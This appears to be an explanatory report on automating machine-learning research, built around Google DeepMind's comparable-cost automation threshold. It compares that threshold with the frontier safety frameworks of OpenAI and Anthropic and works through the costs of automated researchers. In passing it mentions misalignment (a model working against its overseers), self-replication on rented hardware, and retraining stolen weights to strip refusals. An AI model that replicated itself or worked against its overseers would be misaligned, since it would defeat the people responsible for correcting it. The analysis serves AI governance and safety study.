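# Automating machine learning research at comparable cost, and whether it would start an intelligence explosion

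## How AI research is done, and what automating it would mean

Research and development in artificial intelligence (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Specialists at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this work, and they already use AI to help with it. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this practice for people from AI companies, government and academia. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report from that workshop, says that frontier companies use their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to help build better ones.

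If this development went all the way, AI systems would do the research by themselves. Google DeepMind treats one version of this as a critical capability, in which a model can do the work of any of Google's AI capabilities teams at about the same cost. To understand that condition, readers need some idea of what such teams do and what resources their work uses.

### One cycle of work

There is no detailed and widely accepted account yet of how the work divides up, as Toner and colleagues concede, but the outline is clear enough. Suppose a team suspects that its language models would learn mathematics faster if the hard problems came late in training. Someone has to choose that question over a dozen others, because other teams can't use the chips it takes up. The team then designs an experiment, such as training two small models that differ only in the order of their training data and testing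 both at the end. An engineer writes the code and queues the job on the company's chips, and someone watches for crashes while it runs.

If the reordered model scores higher, the team then checks whether the difference is larger than it would be between two runs of the same recipe, and whether the new order or a bug caused it. Many ideas fail at this point. The team tests the rest on a larger model and then on a still larger one, since a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Whatever still helps at that size goes into the recipe for the company's next major model, and the team picks another question.

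Much of this work is drudgery. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes painstaking rounds of adjusting hyperparameters (settings of a training run, such as how strongly each example changes the model), running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs.

Companies usually split AI research between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The jobs overlap, and people in both spend time reading other groups' work and explaining their own. A company also has to raise money, hire staff and buy or rent hardware. Toner and colleagues place those functions outside the core of AI R&D, so an AI system could in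 principle take over the whole research cycle while people still handled funding, hiring and hardware.

### Labour, computing power and data

One of the cycle's three inputs is research labour, the time and judgement of the people doing the work. The best researchers are scarce enough that Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals. Tom Davidson, who studies these questions at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the double digits.

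Data means the text, worked examples and practice tasks from which a model learns. Some of it comes from outside the company, but the company can make much of it using the other two inputs. Reinforcement learning environments, for example, are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have built by hand.

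The same chips provide computing power, or compute, for different purposes. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, as in the cycle above. The final training run produces the model a company releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, distinguishes this run from the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it. Inference compute is used to run a model after training, whether to answer a customer or to write code for the model's own developer.

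Most R&D compute spending seems to go to things other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
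|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are rough. The cost of each final run is estimated from the calculations it required, an assumed rental price for chips and an assumed rate at which the chips did useful work. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million. The rest of each budget covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The shares also measure spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, their share of the calculations is probably smaller. Still, none of these uncertainties comes close to making the final run the main expense at any of the three companies.

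Budgets have grown so fast since then that the proportions may have changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Inference competes with other uses for the same chips. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and in ten of the interviews it came up that chips serving customers are not available for research. Automation would increase this competition, because an automated researcher needs chips to run as well as to do experiments, while a human researcher needs them only for experiments. Money that used to go to salaries would go to inference compute instead.

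### Algorithmic progress

A company can get a better model by using more or faster chips, or by finding a better method. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability with less computing power.

Training a model to reach a certain score might take 1,000 chips 100 days, or 100,000 chip-days. One team finds a better way to filter the training data, which cuts the requirement by a fifth, to 80,000 chip-days. A second team changes the model's internal design and saves another fifth, which leaves 64,000. A third improvement of the same proportion brings the figure to 51,200. At $2 an hour per chip, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, the cost has dropped from $4.8 million to about $2.5 million. Together, these three modest improvements have made the method almost twice as efficient.

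The company can instead use all of the original 100,000 chip-days with the new method and get a model that would have taken about 195,000 with the old one. Researchers call this a gain in effective compute because, with the same chips, the company can train as if it had nearly twice as many. Some companies now track effective compute by measuring how much compute it takes to reach a fixed training loss, which is a measure of a model's error on its training data.

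Better methods can also lower the cost of running a trained model. If a new technique halves the computation needed for each answer, the same chips can run twice as many copies. When those copies are doing AI research, the saving enlarges the research workforce, which is the starting point for the idea of a software feedback loop.

### Assistance, acceleration and full automation

Researchers use "automation" to mean very different things. Toner and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D. Field and colleagues asked interviewees about systems that "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, but they also cite a much stricter definition, which requires a system to be able to substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading company. The companies automated their research some time ago under the loose definitions, but a system that writes excellent code and can't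 choose the next experiment would not meet the strict one.

This report distinguishes between assistance, acceleration and full automation. Assistance means that a person does the work and AI helps with pieces of it, for instance by completing a function or explaining an error message. Acceleration means that the research as a whole goes faster as a result. Full automation means that AI does the research without human researchers.

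Even a large acceleration of research is further from full automation than it sounds, because output still depends on the number of researchers. If a tool doubles the output of each member of a team of ten, the team produces as much as twenty people used to. But if the ten resign, the output is zero, and to double it again with the same tool, the company has to find ten more people as good as the ones it has. The size of a fully automated team depends instead on how many copies of the model the company can afford to run.

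Real systems fall in between, and a system can automate some parts of the cycle more than others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an openly published model for mathematics and search, grades the running and monitoring of experiments on five levels. At the first level, people design and launch the experiments, and AI helps to interpret individual results. At the second, AI launches runs from fixed templates and retries those that fail. At the third, it designs routine experiments and adapts the plan, but refers major failures and budget changes to people. At the fourth, it plans and runs a series of experiments after people set the objectives and resource limits. The system chooses the research questions only at the fifth level.

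Who checks the work and who makes the final decisions are separate questions. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the delegation of AI R&D into execution, review and decision-making. Dec ​isions include setting the direction of research and approving costly or irreversible steps, such as a large training run or a release. They regard the handover as complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do all three. A company might have a model that could run a research team unaided but still require a person to approve every experiment. The model would then have crossed a threshold based on capability, even though no one at the company had lost a job.

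Measuring how close a model is to full automation is harder than defining it. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks in four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), so a high score is decent evidence that a model can do the engineering part of the research cycle but weak evidence that it can do the scientific part. Toner and colleagues point out that the data may therefore show little progress at the top levels until shortly before full automation.

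### Model weights and kinds of access

An automated researcher would be a computer file, plus the chips and software to run it. The file mainly contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An automated researcher also differs from a human one in that its weights can be copied for almost nothing.

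Most people who use a frontier model don't have its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests), and receive answers. The developer sets the price and can keep records, refuse certain requests and close accounts. But someone who downloads openly published weights, or steals secret ones, can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Some open models are small enough to run on a personal computer, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

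A developer with only service access to a model can transfer part of its ability to another model by training the second on the first one's outputs, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose. MiniMax did this without ever having Claude's weights.

A developer can also keep a model for its own staff. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small and partly self-selected (25 of the 182 people invited took part), so the proportions should not carry much weight, and the researchers' reasons are more useful. Those who expected internal use mentioned competitive advantage and scarce chips, while those who expected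 release pointed out that companies need revenue and investors.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the idea that machines might improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he finished in May 1964 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

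Present-day writers use the term "intelligence explosion" for a period in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They also tend to have the process start at a lower level of AI capability. Field and colleagues place the critical milestone at systems that can do the work of today's AI researchers, which requires much less than surpassing everyone at everything.

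Good argues from what a machine could do to what would then happen, and whether the second follows from the first depends partly on the cost of automated research. Somebody has to pay for the time a machine spends designing its successor. If an hour of machine research cost a thousand times as much as an hour of human research, companies would hardly use it, even though the machine could do the work. As the hourly cost falls, a company can hand over more of the design work to machines and buy more research in total.

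Good considered cost when answering the objection that nobody would build a machine as intelligent as a man when ordinary human brains are easier to come by. He agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that, if such a machine were possible, an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, which is best read as a guess that the step from human ability to something far beyond it is small.

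Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, objected to the phrase "human-level AI" because a machine's skills develop at different rates, so by the time it matches humans at the last skill, it will be far ahead of them in others. The term in her title is clumsy, but it combines ability and cost in a single condition. Google DeepMind's threshold also combines them, but only for AI research.

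## What the comparable-cost threshold says

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and, for each, the minimum capabilities the model would need. It calls these minimums critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Three of the current levels concern misuse, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. Two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the company's term for AI R&D. The comparable-cost threshold is one of these two, officially named "ML R&D automation level 1".

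Under the current wording, in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities, with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The framework's glossary defines none of these phrases, so readers have to rely on their ordinary meaning.

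### The definition, clause by clause

The word "can" makes the threshold a test of ability. Google tries to test its models with suitable scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) and inference compute, because people are likely to build such systems around the model. So a model that needs other software to replace the team can still meet the threshold.

If "fully automate" means what it appears to mean, the model must replace the research team without human help. A model that still needed one senior scientist to pick the questions would not meet the threshold, even if that scientist could now run twenty projects at once. But the definition covers only the team's own work, so on the most natural reading, human managers could still set goals and approve budgets.

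The word "any" means that a model must be able to replace every capabilities team to reach the threshold. If Google has forty such teams and a model can replace only thirty-nine, it has not reached the threshold. The cost condition also applies to each team separately. Suppose all forty teams cost the same, and the model can do the work of thirty-nine at half their cost and the work of the last one at five times its cost. Google could automate all forty and cut its total bill by almost 40%, but the model would still miss the threshold because of the last team.

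"Any" can also mean "at least one", in which case a model would meet the threshold if it could replace only the easiest team. Earlier versions of the threshold count against that reading because they required automation of the whole research process. A harder ambiguity, which the definition doesn't resolve, is whether the model must be able to replace all the teams at once. Replacing one team while thirty-nine human teams check and use its results is easier than replacing all forty, which would leave no human teams to catch mistakes.

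The comparison is with Google's own researchers, so a model that could replace only a typical university group would not qualify. Teams that work on safety or on products don't seem to count, because they don't focus on improving capabilities. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still be of little use for safety research. It is unclear whether a team that designs AI chips would count, since better chips improve capabilities only indirectly.

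"Approximately" and "comparable" both loosen the cost condition, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for either. Surely a model that costs 10% more than the team qualifies and one that costs ten times as much doesn't, but readers could disagree about one that costs twice as much. A cheaper model presumably qualifies too, since otherwise the threshold would stop applying just when automation became attractive.

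The definition sets no time limit. If a team needs a year and $10 million for a project, a model that finishes it in a month for the same money meets the condition. A model that takes three years arguably does too, although only the faster model would speed up AI progress much.

### From a fraction of labour costs to comparable costs

The threshold originally had a much stricter cost requirement. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, included a "Machine Learning R&D level 2" for models that could automate the AI R&D pipeline "at a fraction of human labor costs", which it said might enable "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the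 one before, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into two years. No real process could continue like that, but even the early part of such a curve would be very fast.

| Version | What the model automates | Cost condition | Companion level for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | the AI R&D pipeline | a fraction of human labour costs | could significantly speed up research, e.g. triple the pace of algorithmic progress |
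| 2.0, February 2025 | the AI R&D pipeline | competitive with people who use AI tools | can speed up or has sped up AI progress, e.g. to twice its 2020–2024 rate |
| 3.0, September 2025 | the work of any Google team focused on AI capabilities | approximately comparable, all-inclusive | has sped up AI progress substantially from historical rates |
| 3.1, April 2026 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

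The names have changed too. In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, "Autonomy level 1" was a separate threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 2.0 (2025) removed that threshold and gave the name "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1" to the threshold for automating research. The current name and wording come from version 3.0 (2025). Version 3.1 only moved the threshold into a combined section on ML R&D and misalignment (the risk that a model works against the people in charge of it).

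The new cost condition mainly means that a model reaches the threshold earlier, before it saves any money. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team costs $10 million a year, a model able to do its work costs $40 million, and the model's cost halves every six months. The model reaches comparable cost after one year. If "a fraction" means half, it would meet the 2024 condition six months later. If it means a tenth, it would meet that condition about 20 months after reaching comparable cost.

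Counting all costs instead of only labour costs probably also makes the threshold easier to meet. Suppose a research team costs $10 million a year in salaries and $40 million in experiment compute, and a model that replaces it costs $20 million to run and needs the same experiments. The model costs twice as much as the people. Including the experiments, however, automated research costs $60 million against $50 million for the human team, a 20% difference that is easy to call approximately comparable.

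Version 2.0 had a sentence that made the threshold harder to meet by comparing the model with "humans augmented by AI tools". If tools double the output of a ten-person team, the model has to produce what twenty unaided people would, for the price of ten people and their tools. The condition is stricter still if those tools include the model itself. The team can then give the model as much work as it likes and keep people for whatever they do better, so the model alone produces as much for the same money only if the people add no more value than they cost. Google DeepMind dropped the sentence in version 3.0, but Google's teams now use AI tools, so comparing a model with a real team gives much the same result.

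Google DeepMind gave no reason for changing the cost condition, either in the framework or in its announcements. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which announced version 2.0, explains why models that can automate AI research need strong security but doesn't discuss what they cost. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, says the company "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that need the most rigorous governance, a reason that could justify almost any change of wording.

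The description of the danger is a better clue, because it has hardly changed. In all four versions, the concern is that someone with access to the model and enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities beyond those in the other critical levels. Version 2.0 added that this could be catastrophic if there were no effective defence, and version 3.0 added AI systems to those who might do it. Google DeepMind now associates this danger with a model that is no cheaper than people, and recommends stronger security for it than for any other level, so it apparently doesn't think automated research has to save money to be dangerous.

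### The acceleration level

The companion threshold is "ML R&D acceleration level 1". A model reaches it if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. The definition has no cost condition, so a model would qualify even if Google spent ten times its old research budget on AI agents and the rate of progress only doubled because of them.

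Google can establish that a model has reached this level only after the acceleration has happened. Earlier versions of the threshold could be met in advance, because version 2.0 required only that a model could accelerate progress, and version 1.0 depended on what would happen if a leading lab deployed the model widely. Those versions also gave a factor of two or three as an example of the acceleration required, while version 3.0 is less precise and gives neither a figure nor a reference period. If "historical rates" come to include the last few years, a steady acceleration may never look substantial, because the comparison rate would keep rising too.

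A model can reach either of the two levels without the other. If Google replaced its teams one for one with automated teams of equal cost and output, it would get the same amount of research for the same money, so its research would be automated but not accelerated. Conversely, AI tools might accelerate progress a great deal while every team still needed its people.

Google DeepMind may judge both the acceleration and automation levels partly by its own rate of progress. When it tests for misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. But it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does, so it treats its own experience as good evidence of what a model can do there. The argument is reasonable for acceleration, which concerns the company's own rate of progress. It is weaker for automation,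 because if the company has never tried to run a team without people, the speed of its existing teams is little evidence of whether it could.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar policies with different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (current version April 2025) has two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

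In the AI self-improvement category, a model is at High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is at Critical if it can fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this: an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist, or a generational improvement in models (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

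The *Preparedness Framework* may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still using the existing framework to classify its model Astra, though the level in question was for cybersecurity.

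Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its threshold at dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic has defined as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. In 2025 the policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

| Threshold | What a model has to do | Standard of comparison | Cost condition |
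|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, automation | replace any capabilities team | Google's own teams | about the same, all-inclusive |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | have made AI progress substantially faster | historical rates | none |
| OpenAI, High | help as much as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | none |
| OpenAI, Critical | be a superhuman research scientist, or bring about progress at five times the pace | human scientists, or progress in 2024 | none |
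| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | bring about progress at twice the pace | average progress, 2018 to 2024 | none |

A model could meet one company's threshold and miss another's. One that did better research than any human scientist but cost fifty times as much as a human team would be at OpenAI's Critical level but would miss Google DeepMind's comparable-cost threshold. A model that was exactly as good as Google's teams at the same cost, and that Google ran in small numbers, would cross the comparable-cost threshold. But it would be neither superhuman nor the cause of faster progress, so it would show neither of OpenAI's signs and would not meet Anthropic's definition. A third model might double the pace of AI progress as an assistant while people still chose every experiment. It would meet Anthropic's definition and probably reach Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but it would not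 reach OpenAI's Critical level or the comparable-cost threshold.

A speed threshold covers faster progress from any cause, including causes nobody foresaw when writing the policy, but a company has to use a model widely before it can observe the effect. A threshold based on the kind of worker replaced allows tests before deployment, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is too expensive for practical use from one that a company would run thousands of copies of. The cost condition makes that distinction. A company could also check it on a small scale by giving one team's next project to the model and comparing the results and costs, although the word "any" means it would eventually have to do this for the team whose work is hardest to automate.

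### Whether anyone can measure them

The most detailed criticism of the speed approach is *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, has no way to tell when two steps between models are equivalent, and doesn't specify how long "several months" is. The sign of a superhuman research scientist also has no benchmark or test method.

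To show how poor the available measurements are, the post cites Epoch AI's estimate of how long pre-training methods (those for the first and largest stage of training) take to double in efficiency. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the post infers that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the uncertainty. The interval alone doesn't establish this, since its ends differ by a factor of about three. But Epoch AI was estimating a long-run trend, and a few months of progress would provide much less data. Many recent improvements also come from later stages of training, where measurement is worse. The post therefore seems right that nobody could reliably confirm a fivefold acceleration while it was happening.

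The post also argues that the speed criterion takes effect too late. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times the old pace will have made 30 months' worth of progress, which the post rounds up to about three years, before it can confirm that its model is at the Critical level. The post adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 without testing by an outside organisation.

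The post instead proposes a halt once a model can complete, half of the time, tasks that take skilled people two months. An independent body would judge whether a model had reached that point. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, already measures models in this way. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading machine learning conference, though the post acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The proposal is clearer than OpenAI's wording, but it would be difficult to apply because someone would have to collect many tasks that take people months and measure how long people need for them.

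OpenAI does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. Its closest reply is a later proposal for shared standards for all developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. This would give a common scale for comparing successive models. But predicting text is very different from doing research, and later training can make a model a better researcher without improving its text prediction. The proposal also does not specify the exact threshold.

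The same criticism applies more strongly to Google DeepMind's acceleration level than to OpenAI's, because "substantially" is vaguer than "a fifth of the time". The comparable-cost threshold avoids the problem of measuring progress, but it relies on information that only Google has. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability, and that Google DeepMind could better justify its choice of levels. The framework provides for outside experts "as needed" but doesn't specify when that is or what they would see. Outside experts would need a list of Google's capabilities teams, and what each one spends on salaries and chips, to check a claim that no model had reached the comparable-cost threshold.

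## How to reckon the cost of an automated researcher

Deciding whether a model has reached the comparable-cost threshold requires adding up what a research team costs and what the model would cost for the same research. Google DeepMind's phrase "all-inclusive costs" most naturally covers everything the company spends to get the research done, much of which isn't included in salaries or token prices.

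### What people cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a company pays a researcher $300,000 a year in salary and $450,000 in stock. Benefits, payroll taxes and office space add $100,000, and the researcher's portion of the cost of managers, recruiters and support staff adds $150,000. The total is $1 million a year, more than three times the salary. The stock is the hardest item to value, because a grant worth $450,000 when the company makes it may be worth three times as much, or nothing, when the researcher can sell.

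The $1 million includes the cost of failures, because most research ideas don't work and the company pays its staff for the months they spend on the ones that fail. So failures don't make a model worse value if its ideas fail as often as a person's. Only extra failures count against it, such as experiments ruined by a bug that a competent engineer would have caught.

Some human costs may also remain after automation. If the company keeps the managers who set the team's goals, their pay belongs on both sides of the comparison.

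### What the model's work costs

Companies usually charge for a model's work by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a research paper that describes the AI work behind it, gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, found that models' list prices in October 2026 ranged from $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens. A task in that study cost 5.5 cents on average with a GLM model from Z.ai and $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

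An agent reads far more than it writes. It works in turns, such as running a test, reading the error message and editing the code, and at each turn the software around the model sends it the whole transcript again. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a paper on how that software affects costs, cites reports of nearly 100 input tokens for every output token. Providers reduce the cost by storing text the model has already processed and charging about a tenth of the normal price when it is sent again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output made up only about 3% of an agent's tokens on coding tasks but, with this discount, half of its cost. The split would be the same at GPT-6 Sol's prices. Without the discount, output would make up less than a fifth of the cost.

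Running several attempts at once and keeping the best multiplies the cost again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. But copies of the same model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real gain is smaller, and someone still has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Having several agents work together also raises the cost, by a factor of 1.7 to 4.0 per task in *Same Context, Different Agents*, depending on the group of models.

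A company can't easily budget for an automated researcher. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use on coding tasks varied widely between problems and between runs on the same problem. Runs that used more tokens, and so cost more, did not succeed more often.

People who check the model's results or rescue it when it gets stuck cost as much per hour as any other staff. Their time is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on the provider's invoice. Even the invoice may be incomplete. *PCF All The Way Down* leaves charges for web searches out of its costs and gives no price for several pieces of work, because the token counts or rates were unavailable.

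Whether to count the cost of training the model is less clear. If a company spends $1 billion training a model and uses it only to replace 1,000 researchers for a year, training adds $1 million per researcher. That doubles the total if running the model already costs $1 million per researcher replaced, the same as employing one. But a company that trained the model to sell to customers would have paid for the training anyway, and it doesn't count its researchers' university education as a cost either. Leaving training out seems right in that case, but not when the company built the model mainly for its own research.

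Google also doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Its direct costs are chips, electricity and staff, which probably total well below what customers pay. But when chips are scarce, the cost also includes the revenue Google gives up by not serving customers, and the list price is a reasonable first guess at that revenue.

### Whether experiments belong in the account

"All-inclusive" seems to cover experiment compute. Counting it makes the threshold easier to meet if the model needs the same experiments as the team, but a model may need more or fewer. The earlier team spends $10 million a year on staff and $40 million on experiment compute. If "approximately comparable" allows the model to cost up to 25% more, a model that needs the same experiments could cost up to $22.5 million a year to run, compared with $12.5 million if experiment compute weren't counted.

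| Costs that count | Experiments the model needs | Most the model can cost to run |
|---|---|---|
| staff or model only | not counted | $12.5 million |
| everything | same as the team, $40 million | $22.5 million |
| everything | half as many again, $60 million | $2.5 million |
| everything | a fifth fewer, $32 million | $30.5 million |

If the model's judgement is worse than the team's and it needs 50% more experiments, it can cost no more than a quarter as much as the staff. For a team like this one, a model's skill at choosing experiments matters more than the price of its tokens.

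The argument for counting experiments is that a company could otherwise make a model look cheap by letting it waste chips. The argument against is that a large shared expense hides the difference between the two kinds of labour. If experiments took up 90% of a team's budget, a model that cost three and a half times as much as the staff would still qualify. Reporting both ratios, with and without experiments, would avoid the problem, but the definition asks for only one. (How far a shortage of experiment compute would hold back progress is a separate matter from who pays for it.)

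### A worked example for one researcher

In this illustration, a researcher costs $1 million a year and output tokens cost $20 per million, twice GPT-6 Sol's price but well below that of the most expensive models. If output tokens were the only expense, $1 million would buy 50 billion of them a year, or about 1,600 a second. At that rate, 32 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, could work day and night for the price of one person. If half the money goes to input, as in the coding measurements, the budget falls to 25 billion output tokens and 16 agents.

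The cost also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the researcher finishes 50 pieces of work a year, at $20,000 each, and half of the model's attempts at the same work are good enough. A colleague spends four hours checking each attempt, which costs $2,000 at $500 an hour ($1 million a year spread over 2,000 working hours). Assigning the work and dealing with problems costs another $2,000 for each finished piece.

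At parity, the company has $20,000 to spend on each finished piece. After supervision, $18,000 remains for two attempts, or $9,000 each. Checking takes $2,000 of that and leaves $7,000 for tokens. Half of the $7,000 goes on output, which buys 175 million output tokens. Over 100 attempts a year, the total is 17.5 billion output tokens, enough for 11 agents. In general, the token budget for each attempt is

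p × (V − S) − K,

where p is the success rate, V is what the person's work costs per finished piece, S is the cost of supervision per finished piece, and K is the cost of checking one attempt.

| Success rate | Average attempts per success | Token budget per attempt | Output tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | $14,200 | 355 million |
| 50% | 2 | $7,000 | 175 million |
| 20% | 5 | $1,600 | 40 million |
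| 10% | 10 | none | none |

At a success rate of 10%, checking ten attempts costs $20,000, as much as the researcher, so any spending on tokens makes the model more expensive. At the higher success rates, the same money still buys a group of agents in place of one person, but a much smaller group than the token price alone suggests.

If a model fully automates a team's work, the checking has to be automated too. Suppose a second copy of the model checks each attempt for a fifth of what the attempt cost, and nobody supervises. Even with a 10% success rate, the budget for each attempt is then about $1,700. But the checker may let bad work through. If it approves every good result and one bad result in ten, then out of 100 attempts it approves the ten good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones, so nearly half of the accepted results are wrong. The team's accounts don't include what those errors cost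 whoever builds on the results.

### Measured costs of AI and human work

Direct comparisons of this kind are scarce. The philosopher Toby Ord made one in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how the length of software task that an agent can complete half the time increases with spending on tokens. Length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Ord divided the cost of a task by its length to get an hourly cost, which he could compare with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

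| Model | Cost per human-hour of work, shorter tasks | Cost per human-hour of work, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

GPT-5 was far cheaper than the engineer on 45-minute tasks but cost as much on two-hour tasks. Its cost rose from about $10 to about $240, roughly 25-fold, for a task less than three times as long, whereas the engineer's cost would have risen in proportion to the time. Because the agent fails at half of the two-hour tasks, each success costs at least twice as much as an attempt.

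Ord treats the chart with caution. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates, and he suspects the true costs were several times lower. The chart covers only a few models, and METR was trying to find each model's best performance, not the cheapest way to reach it. Newer models have since replaced all three. The rise in hourly cost within each model's curve is better evidence than the dollar amounts, because an error in a model's price would move the whole curve without changing its shape.

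The comparison also depends on which human the agent is compared with. The human in the worked example costs $500 an hour, which makes even o3's $350 look cheap. A company could therefore call the same agent cheaper than a frontier researcher and more expensive than an ordinary engineer, though METR's software tasks don't test whether it could do the researcher's job.

### Why long tasks cost so much more

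Part of the reason is the growing transcript. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the software resends the whole transcript every turn, a task of 100 turns uses about 10 million input tokens and a task of 200 turns about 40 million, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input. Discounts for stored text make both tasks cheaper but don't change that ratio. Software can replace old parts of the transcript with a summary, but in *Same Context, Different Agents* this raised the cost per task by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Summarizing might be more worthwhile on longer tasks.

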